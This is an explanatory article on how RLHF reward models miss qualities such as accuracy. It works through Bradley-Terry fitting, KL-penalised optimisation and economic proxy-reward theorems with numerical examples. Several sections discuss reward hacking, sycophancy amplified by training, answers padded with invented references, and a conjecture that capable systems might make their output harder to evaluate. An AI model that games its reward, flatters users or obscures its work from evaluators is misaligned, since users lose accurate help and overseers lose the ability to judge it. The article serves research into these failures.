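# Reward model blind spots: qualities that preference training does not reward

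## How preference training works and where a quality can be lost

A reward model scores a language model's answers and is trained on people's choices between answers. Late in the training of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the assistant writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A blind spot is a quality that matters to users but has little or no effect on the score. For example, the score may barely depend on whether advice contains an error that an expert would need an hour to find, or whether advice that reads well today will do harm in six months.

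The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues with popularising its present form. OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in March 2022, set the pattern that Lambert (2026) calls canonical in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*: fine-tune a model on human demonstrations, fit a reward model to human comparisons, then run reinforcement learning against that reward model. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al.) found that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. So comparisons carry a lot of information about what users want, but the qualities they omit remain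 a problem.

### From choices to a score

Preference training starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They give it a prompt, sample two answers and ask a rater which is better. Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain win or loss before fitting the reward model. Lambert also notes that the preferred answer is only better than the other one shown, so both may be wrong, and that in a multi-turn conversation the rater normally judges only the last turn.

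Each comparison is stored in a table with only three columns: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. How hurried the rater was and what she knew about the subject affect her choice, but the table doesn't record this hidden context.

To turn the table into scores, developers usually assume a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

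Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Fitting adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on differences in score.

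An answer can be better or worse on many quality dimensions, such as accuracy, brevity or lasting benefit, but the reward model gives it a single score, r. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as multidimensional but "squashed into one number", and notes that they also drift over time and vary with framing. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace part of the problem to the optimisation methods that reinforcement learning borrowed from control engineering. In that field, a reward such as low energy use defines success outright, whereas a model of human preference does not. The score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, the answer's actual value to the user, which nobody measures.

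Raters also disagree with one another. Casper and colleagues list agreement rates between 63% and 77% across three well-known projects. They add that current methods treat this disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail.

### From a score to a trained assistant

The language model now becomes the policy, meaning the thing that training changes: a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. The model as it stood before this step is the reference policy, π_ref. Training looks for the policy that maximises

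E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models trained with reinforcement learning often produce nonsensical text.

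The best policy for this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training reweights answers that the model could already give. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training, and raters favour the first 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the reward model captures this preference exactly, the new odds at the optimum are 3 to the power 1/β, which is 9 to 1 at β = 0.5 and 59,049 to 1 at β = 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a modest majority among raters can still lead the assistant to choose the preferred answer almost every time. If the two answers differ only in something that never affected the raters' choices, their scores are equal, and the odds between them stay the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

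Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. They solve the formula above for r, which gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When they substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula, the extra term cancels, leaving an ordinary classification loss on the policy itself. This loss uses the same table of chosen and rejected answers, so a quality missing from that table is also missing from DPO's training signal.

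### What developers reward in 2026

Reinforcement learning has grown from a small final step in training into the largest use of computing. Lambert cites estimates that post-training rose from 5% to 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026. Much of this growth has little to do with human preferences, because learned scores are now only one of several reward signals (the numbers that training tries to raise).

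When a program can check a response, developers use automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests or an answer matches the known solution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't checkable. For open-ended tasks, developers use learned scores, AI judges and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that when a rubric is used, an AI judge, called the verifier in this role, assesses each criterion, and a formula then combines the results into one number.

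Some developers still use the penalised objective when a simple rule replaces the reward model. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model trained this way to predict whether a coding agent's work passes its tests. The rule awards +1 or −1, and training maximises that reward minus the same penalty. Other developers drop the penalty, as in the runs described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

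Two companies have described in some detail how they mix reward methods. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it replaced conventional reward models with the policy, which judges answers using rubrics and only a small set of human annotations. NVIDIA kept more of the older method, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It sends each training sample to an automatic check or a reward model. It also trains a separate "alignment teacher" for chat, partly on newly collected preference data. A judging model compares each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4, and the reward is the mean of its scores across the rubrics. The released Super model later learns to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on 20% of the prompts in one stage of training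 and 30% in the next.

The leading laboratories also still use human choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and also describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution. According to Lambert, the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. An AI judge that replaces a human rater can also overlook qualities, and a rubric gives no credit for criteria that nobody wrote down.

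### Four places where a quality can drop out

A quality that matters to the user can fail to affect the reward model's score, r, for four reasons. The rater may be unable to perceive it, or may perceive it but give it little weight. The fitted model may fail to capture it even though the labels reflect it. Or the quality may not be a property of a single answer.

Suppose a user who has moved abroad asks when her tax return is due. One answer gives the right date, and another, equally fluent, gives a date two months too late. A rater who does not know the rule and has three minutes for the task will choose by style or at random, so the correct date is not rewarded. Casper and colleagues call this partial observability and give an example from robotics. People trained a simulated hand to grasp an object by judging flat images, and the hand learned to move between them and the object, which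 they could not distinguish on the screen from reaching for it. Extra time does not always solve the problem. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

Sometimes the rater notices a difference between two answers but gives it little weight. Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. One answer takes three lines, and the other has headings, an explanation of limescale and a section on safety. The rater notices that the short answer would be easier to use in a kitchen, but she picks the long one because it looks like more work went into it. Lambert lists length and formatting among the familiar biases in preference data, along with flattery and the outsized influence of an answer's opening words.

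A quality with a small positive weight in the reward can almost disappear from the assistant's answers. Suppose brevity on its own wins 52% of comparisons and looking thorough wins 75%. By the formulas, at β = 0.1, brevity multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.2 and looking thorough multiplies them by 59,049. If the two contributions to the score simply add up, the long answer is favored over the short one by about 26,500 to 1, so in practice the assistant will almost never be brief.

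Recording choices only as wins and losses makes the problem worse, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values one type of answer at 1. She values another type at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when she overlooks its merit. The first type wins most comparisons and gets the higher score, even though her valuations of the second average 4.

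A quality can also be lost when the labels are excellent. Suppose nurses rate health answers and reliably prefer those that send a user to a doctor when the symptoms are dangerous. In the data, those answers also tend to contain the phrase "seek medical attention". A reward model that responds to the phrase fits the labels about as well as one that responds to the symptoms. It will then give a high score to an answer that uses the phrase for mild sunburn, and a low score to one that tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance but doesn't use the phrase. Casper and colleagues note that many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data. More labels of the same kind would not help much. The nurses would need to rate pairs in which the phrase appears in answers about mild symptoms or is missing from good answers about dangerous ones. The problem also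 tends to grow during training, because the policy drifts towards answers unlike those in the data, where the reward model is least reliable.

Some qualities cannot be judged from a single answer. Suppose thirty pupils in one class ask an assistant for help with the same essay. Each receives a clear, well-argued draft, but all thirty drafts make the same argument, and by the end of term the pupils write worse than before. A rater who saw only one of the drafts would be right to praise it. The reward function r(x, y) takes one prompt and one answer, so it cannot account for the similarity between the drafts or the decline in the pupils' writing.

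Preference training can reduce variety because, if one answer has the highest score, the policy maximizes average reward by giving that answer every time. Only the penalty term counters this, and it preserves at most the variety the reference policy had. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's outputs less diverse. They say this loss can be beneficial or harmful depending on the case, but that some preferences, such as those about gender balance, concern the whole distribution of answers. Preference training also misses effects that build up over many conversations when raters judge only one turn. Long conversations are also expensive to label, so developers leave them out of the data to stay within budget.

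### Blind spots and spurious features

A reward can also fail in the opposite direction, by favouring a spurious feature, which is a property that raises the reward but adds nothing for the user. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins far more than anyone had asked for. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and goblins became more common again.

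The goblins had no obvious blind spot behind them. Very often, though, a spurious feature such as confidence has the same origin as a blind spot such as accuracy. A rater who cannot check accuracy still has to choose, so she relies on something visible that usually goes with it, such as a confident tone. A reward model can make the same substitution. Casper and colleagues warn that if confident wording and correct answers go together in the original model's output, the reward model will learn that confidence is good and training will reinforce it.

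Developers can tell a blind spot from a spurious feature by editing one property of an answer at a time. Accuracy is a blind spot if the score stays the same when only the facts change, and tone is a spurious feature if the score changes when only the tone does. Developers can correct for a spurious feature by subtracting points for length or a confident tone, much as OpenAI deleted its goblin reward. Accuracy would still go unrewarded until the people or programs supplying the reward had a new way to find out which answer was right.

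## What theory proves about optimising a reward that leaves something out

A quality that training ignores might get worse, stay the same or even improve. Economists asked the same question about employees decades before assistants such as ChatGPT, and much of the theory about AI adapts their answer.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, and argued that a fixed wage would do better. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more goods of lower quality or, if inspectors keep the quality up, neglect the shared machines.

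The reason is easiest to see with two tasks and no measurement error. Suppose a worker spends time t₁ on one task and t₂ on the other, and the employer pays rates α₁ and α₂ for them on top of a fixed wage. The worker's private cost C depends only on her total time, so she maximises

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An hour on either task takes her the same effort, so if α₁ is higher than α₂ she spends all her time on the first. An employer who can't measure the second task has to set α₂ to zero, and then even the smallest bonus for the first makes her neglect the second entirely. With no bonus, she has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide her time as the employer asks.

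Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure output well, provided the worker would do a decent amount of work without a bonus. More generally, they find that the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure.

They also suggest splitting the job, so that one worker does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. That is hard to copy in a language model, since a single answer has to be accurate, brief and useful. The fixed wage has a closer counterpart in optimising the reward less. A large β in the training objective keeps the policy close to the reference policy, which already has some of each quality, much as a salaried teacher already does some of every task.

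### An optimiser that goes all the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens if the optimisation goes on indefinitely. In their model, the world has L attributes a designer cares about, and her utility U rises with each one. She gives a machine a proxy reward that depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the machine reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine raises the proxy reward until it approaches the highest value the constraint allows, and the model assumes nothing else about its route.

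The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The numbers below use a starting point and a floor of zero that are not in the paper and were added for illustration. The system raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers diversity and well-being equally.

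| State | Proxy reward (first two) | True utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, raising the proxy reward by one unit takes only a seventh of a unit from diversity and well-being. At (7, 7, 1, 1) it takes seven units, and the last step raises the proxy by 0.14 while lowering diversity and well-being by 2. A designer who watched only the proxy would see improvement at every step in the table.

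Their Theorem 1 says that if the machine settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute that is in the proxy. That would increase the proxy reward, so the machine could not have settled.

The designer can still end up better off. With a floor of zero, a machine that starts from (1, 1, 1, 1) raises utility from 4 to 14.1.

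Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that leaves something out brings utility below u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy reward. From that state, the machine can lower an omitted attribute and raise a rewarded one, which gives a higher proxy reward than any state in the set. A machine that maximises the proxy must therefore leave the set. The same argument works for every u, however low.

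Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, they can construct a proxy and a path along which the proxy reward reaches its maximum while utility keeps returning to at least u. Subject to two technical requirements, the condition holds whenever each attribute becomes less valuable relative to the resources it uses as the designer gets more of it.

The premise about how far qualities can fall is questionable for language models. An answer can't be less accurate than completely wrong, or longer than the maximum length, so its own qualities can only deteriorate so far. Its effects on someone's health or savings can get much worse than that. The KL penalty also stops training well short of the maximum that the theorems describe.

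### Two ways out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first solution requires the machine to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. They prove that if the designer then sets the proxy equal to her utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Starting from (1, 1, 5, 5), worth 12, such a machine would move to (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), it could not improve anything, because the last two attributes already take up 98 of the 100 units and the first two use the rest. They acknowledge that it's difficult to make a machine avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The KL penalty is roughly similar, but it limits the overall change in the policy's probabilities, and a small overall change can still include a large change in one quality.

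In the second escape, the designer updates the proxy while the machine optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. In the example this is 1/(2s), where s is the attribute's current value, so at (1, 1, 7, 7) it is 0.5 for the first two attributes and 0.07 for the last two. By Theorem 3, if the proxy consists of the J most sensitive attributes, any increase in it also increases utility, provided the state stays close enough to where it started. The first two attributes are therefore the right proxy until (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop.

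The guarantee also assumes that the designer steps in often enough relative to how fast the machine changes the world, and that the machine is efficient, meaning it doesn't destroy omitted attributes for no gain in the proxy. Without efficiency, the worst case is so bad that the safest choice is to switch the machine off immediately.

Combining the two escapes works better than using either alone. In each round, the designer puts only the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the machine holds the others fixed. This provably converges to the best possible state. From (1, 1, 7, 7), a first round on one such pair gives (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18, and a second round on the other pair gives (5, 5, 5, 5).

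All of this assumes that the designer sees the whole state of the world between rounds and knows how much each attribute matters. Her only limitation is that she can't put everything in the reward at once. Neither solution helps a rater who can't tell the right tax deadline from the wrong one, because she would never find out that accuracy had dropped.

### Scarce effort in a language model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, bring the economists' argument closer to current systems. They assume that an answer has N quality dimensions and the evaluation covers K of them. The language model has a limited amount of effort, which in practice means computation. Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The true value of the answer is the sum of these qualities, each multiplied by its true weight wᵢ.

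The language model behaves as if it were maximising a similar sum with different weights, which they call effective weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers, where rᵢ is its weight in the reward
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it doesn't cover

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the model's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest comes from aims the model has taken on from its designer. One proposal is to estimate λ by comparing how a model behaves with and without evaluation.

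By the paper's Proposition 1, the model puts no more than the ideal amount of effort into any uncovered dimension, and usually less, and the answer is worth less than it could be. The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to its true weight, which is lowest for the uncovered dimensions. If the model gave an uncovered dimension more than its ideal effort, it would do the same for every other dimension and exceed its effort budget.

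In a worked example with two dimensions, each has a true weight of 1, quality is the square root of effort, the budget is 1 and λ is 0.5. The reward covers only the first dimension, with weight 2, so the effective weights are 1.5 and 0.5. With square roots, effort divides in proportion to the squares of these weights, so 0.9 goes to the first dimension and 0.1 to the second. The ideal split is 0.5 each. Compared with that split, the uncovered quality falls from 0.71 to 0.32, while overall value falls from 1.41 to 1.26, or about 11%. A user who judged only the overall value might not notice that one quality had dropped by more than half.

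Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index. They argue that developers can compute it before releasing a model by measuring how a reward model's score responds to each quality. They also state that, when all dimensions respond to effort in the same way, a covered dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1, but this isn't true in general. If three equally important dimensions have indices of 3, 1.2 and 0.5, again with square-root production, they get 84%, 13% and 2% of the effort, against an ideal of 33% each. The second dimension gets less than half of its ideal share despite an index above 1, because so much effort goes to the first. A quality can therefore get too little effort even when the reward overweights it, if the reward overweights something else more. The index is still useful for ranking equally important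 qualities.

Wang and Huang argue that evaluation falls behind as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality dimension (whether the model used it correctly), and so does each pair of tools that interact. If one pair in five interacts, ten tools bring 19 dimensions, a hundred bring 1,090 and a thousand bring about 101,000. Developers who evaluate two dimensions per tool can cover everything at ten tools, but only 18% at a hundred and 2% at a thousand. For full coverage, the number of dimensions they evaluate would have to grow with the square of the number of tools, and Wang and Huang think no developer will keep that up.

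The decline in coverage follows from the counting. The further conclusion that neglect of the uncovered dimensions becomes more and more severe relies on Proposition 1, which doesn't establish it. In the square-root case with effective weights of 1.5 and 0.5, neglect becomes less severe as coverage falls. When the evaluation covers K of N dimensions, an uncovered dimension gets a fraction 1/(1 + 8K/N) of its ideal effort, which is 20% when the evaluation covers half the dimensions, 56% when it covers a tenth and 93% when it covers a hundredth. This happens because diminishing returns prevent a few rewarded dimensions from absorbing much of the effort budget.

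The conclusion does hold if the reward becomes more concentrated as coverage narrows. Suppose the total reward weight grows with the number of dimensions, N, and is split evenly among the K covered ones, so that each has a weight of N/K. When a tenth of the dimensions are covered, each uncovered dimension gets only 8% of its ideal effort. So the danger in adding tools depends heavily on how strongly developers reward the few dimensions they can check.

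Proposition 1 also assumes the evaluation is fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start putting effort into making its output harder to evaluate, but they have only a partial argument for this.

### A single number can include everything

Wang and Huang argue that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, so K equals 1 and almost everything falls outside the evaluation. They are responding to an objection to the tools argument, which is that a single evaluator could cover every dimension at once by judging the whole result.

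But the true value in their own model is also a single number. A reward equal to that number would lead the language model to the ideal division of effort, even though K would be 1 by their count. Adding the qualities together loses information, since the total doesn't show whether an answer is accurate or merely brief, but training can prefer the better answer without that information.

Proposition 1 relies on the assumption, in the formula for effective weights, that the reward gives some dimensions no weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the same assumption when they let the proxy depend on only J attributes. Both papers prove what follows from an omission, but not that a reward has to omit anything. Finding out whether a particular reward model leaves out accuracy requires examining the raters, the data and the scores.

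The result also depends heavily on the assumption that effort is scarce. If a model checks its facts more carefully, its answer may become clearer as well as more accurate, and a reward for clarity alone could then improve accuracy. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a quality the reward covers can improve one it leaves out, but they expect some neglect to remain unless the two always go together.

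A reward can also fail badly without leaving out any quality. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves between three states. It starts in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward M. It then returns to the common state and has to wait a long time before it can try again. If M is 100 and the wait is about 100 steps, the agent averages about 1 per step by repeating this cycle. Suppose the reward function keeps the goal at 100 but gives the intermediate state 5, because it leads to the goal. The agent then stays in the intermediate state, since 5 per step is more than the cycle gives. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

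Marklund and colleagues show that learning from people's choices can produce this error, because people often choose something for what it leads to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream for her health makes the same choice as someone who prefers the taste. Adding the missing qualities to a reward would not fix this error.

### When an ignored quality rises or falls

The economic models assume scarcity, and under that assumption ignored qualities suffer. A more general result follows from the formula for the optimal policy, without any assumption about effort. Training reweights the reference policy's answers by exp(θr), where θ = 1/β is the strength of optimisation.

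Let g(y) be the amount of some quality in answer y. Its average under the optimal policy, written E_θ[g], is the sum of g · π_ref · exp(θr) over all answers, divided by the sum of π_ref · exp(θr). Differentiating with respect to θ gives

d/dθ E_θ[g] = E_θ[g · r] − E_θ[g] · E_θ[r] = Cov_θ(g, r)

So the average of the quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the quality and the reward among the answers the policy currently gives. Training raises the quality if answers with more of it tend to score higher, and reduces it if they tend to score lower, even if the reward model does not measure it.

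This formula is closely related to the Price equation from biology. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the Price equation for a population of AI systems that design their successors. The change in the average of any trait equals the trait's covariance with fitness plus a term for mutation. In preference training, the reward takes the place of fitness, and exact reweighting has no mutation term.

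Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version for the total change from the reference policy. This change equals the covariance between g and exp(θr) among the reference policy's answers, divided by the average of exp(θr). When θ is small, it is approximately θ · Cov(g, r). They prove a similar formula for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward model score.

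Suppose the reward r and an ignored quality g are both normally distributed across the reference policy's answers to a prompt, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Optimisation at strength θ raises the average of r by θ and changes the average of g by ρθ. At θ = 2, which is β = 0.5, the average reward rises by 2. The average of g rises by 0.6 if ρ is 0.3, does not change if ρ is zero, and falls by 0.6 if ρ is −0.3.

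A drop in g doesn't necessarily leave the user worse off. With ρ = −0.3, r rises by 2 and g falls by 0.6, so if the true value of an answer is r + g, it still rises by 1.4. If g matters five times as much, so that the true value is r + 5g, it falls by 1. Even in the first case, using r + g as the reward would have raised the true value more, by about 2.4, for the same KL divergence from the reference policy.

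The sign of the correlation between the rewarded and ignored qualities depends on how the answers differ. Suppose the rewarded quality of an answer is c + s and the ignored quality is c − s, where c is the answer's overall competence and s is how far its emphasis favours the rewarded quality. If c and s vary independently, the covariance between the two qualities is Var(c) − Var(s). Training on the rewarded quality therefore improves the ignored one if the answers differ mainly in competence, and worsens it if they differ mainly in emphasis. The economists' model of scarce effort is the special case in which competence is fixed and only emphasis varies. A language model's answers vary in both ways. Strong training probably exhausts the differences in competence first, since a model can't exceed its own abilities but can always shift its emphasis further.

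In the normal example the covariance stays constant however hard the training pushes. Elsewhere it can change sign. Suppose a reward simply counts references, and that the reference policy gives three types of answer:

| Type of answer | Share at θ = 0 | Reward | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No references | 50% | 0 | No |
| One genuine reference | 49% | 1 | Yes |
| Three invented references | 1% | 3 | No |

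Accuracy at first rises with reward, from 49% to 66% at θ = 1, then falls to 44% at θ = 2 and 11% at θ = 3. At θ = 10, or β = 0.1, practically every answer has three invented references. Shapira and colleagues warn of this kind of reversal. Exponential weights give more and more influence to the highest scores, so a few extreme answers can outweigh all the others.

Optimisation doesn't always reduce the quality that the reward ignores. Reweighting by exp(θr) changes how often each score occurs, but not the mix of answers that share a score. Let m(r) be the average of the ignored quality among the reference policy's answers that score r. If m never falls as r rises, the overall average can't fall at any strength of optimisation, and if m is flat, the average doesn't change. In the table, m rises from 0 with no references to 1 with one, then falls to 0 with three, and that drop causes the decline.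 The condition also works for best-of-N sampling, which selects by score alone.

A developer could try to check the condition by having experts grade a sample of the reference policy's answers, but strong optimisation favours answers that are rare in such a sample. About 60% of the time, a sample of fifty answers from the distribution in the table would include none of the third type, and accuracy would then seem to rise with reward.

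Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction about direction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

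They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The size of the penalty depends on how much the reward favours agreement on that prompt. How well the correction works depends on the program that detects agreement, and optimising against a faulty detector risks exploiting its errors. Like the two escapes in the recommendation example, the remedy works for something the developer can already measure.

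### Where real training departs from the formula

The covariance result describes a policy that can move probability freely between answers, but a real language model has limited capacity, and its training only approximates the optimal policy.

Suppose a policy gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns nothing. Exact reweighting would keep the odds between the first two at 3 to 1, so the first could never exceed 75%. A basic policy-gradient method instead adjusts a number for each answer, called a logit, in proportion to the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. The average is 0.8, so the first answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the second's at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The odds therefore rise above 3 to 1 although the two rewards are equal, and the first answer's probability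 eventually passes 75%.

Users get more brevity than the formula predicts if the common answer is brief and the rare one is long, and less if the reverse is true. A KL penalty would pull the odds back towards 3 to 1, but some developers now train without one. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines such "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's habits before reinforcement learning affect what the training amplifies.

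Researchers at the safety lab Apollo Research, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, have started to measure these pressures in real training. Their paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They have tested it across several reinforcement learning set-ups.

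## What comparison data can and cannot reveal about a hidden quality

Suppose answers differ only in whether they are accurate and whether they are tidy. The reward model adds a to the score of an accurate answer and t to the score of a tidy one. In this invented example, raters choose an accurate, tidy answer over one that is neither 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% win rate means a score gap of 2.20, so a + t = 2.20.

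The raters also compare accurate but untidy answers with tidy but inaccurate ones, and they choose the accurate one 30% of the time. That means a gap of a − t = −0.85. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.68 and t = 1.52, so accuracy counts less than half as much as tidiness.

Without the conflicting pairs, the data determine only the sum a + t = 2.20, and any split of 2.20 fits equally well. One reward model could put 1.10 on each quality. Another could put all 2.20 on tidiness, which would make accuracy a blind spot and give a tidy wrong answer a 90% chance of beating an untidy right one. More comparisons of the same kind, however many, would not distinguish the two models. The choice between them would depend on the fitting procedure rather than the raters' judgments, for instance on which quality the network detects more easily.

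### When comparisons are enough

The example follows a classical rule about the Bradley–Terry model. For a fixed set of answers, the data determine the scores, up to a constant added to all of them, if a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this idea to reward models, where answers or features can be meaningfully compared only if similar training comparisons connect them. When the data leave several rewards equally plausible, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls them the "feasible set".

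Under ideal conditions, comparison data are consistent with essentially one reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about a rater who sees everything an AI system did and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Her choice probabilities across all pairs determine the total reward of every course of action, up to an added constant, because each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in reward. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so a developer could learn exactly what to train for from unlimited comparisons.

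The theorem needs a rater with one fixed set of values who sees everything and errs only in the way the formula allows.

### Raters who differ for reasons nobody records

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study choices that depend on hidden context. They write the value of answer A as u(A, z), where z is the hidden context, such as the rater's identity, her instructions or a random error in her judgement. For a given z, the rater always picks the answer with the higher value. The data reveal only p(A, B), the share of hidden contexts in which the rater picks A over B.

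Standard reward model fitting provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the pool. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, every pair sampled equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. At the best fit, the wins predicted from the scores must equal the actual wins for each answer. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so answers with more wins have higher scores.

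Borda count ignores how much anyone gains or loses. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant takes 1 unit of value from 80% of users and gives 20 units to the other 20%, users gain 3.2 units on average. Yet a response that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons, and the mention lowers the response's score by 1.39.

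The ranking can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct this case:

| Answer | Value to users | Win rate against the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest (average 6) | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest (average 2.8) | 40% against A, 90% against C | 0.60 |
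| C | 2 for everyone | 40% against A, 10% against B | 0.33 |

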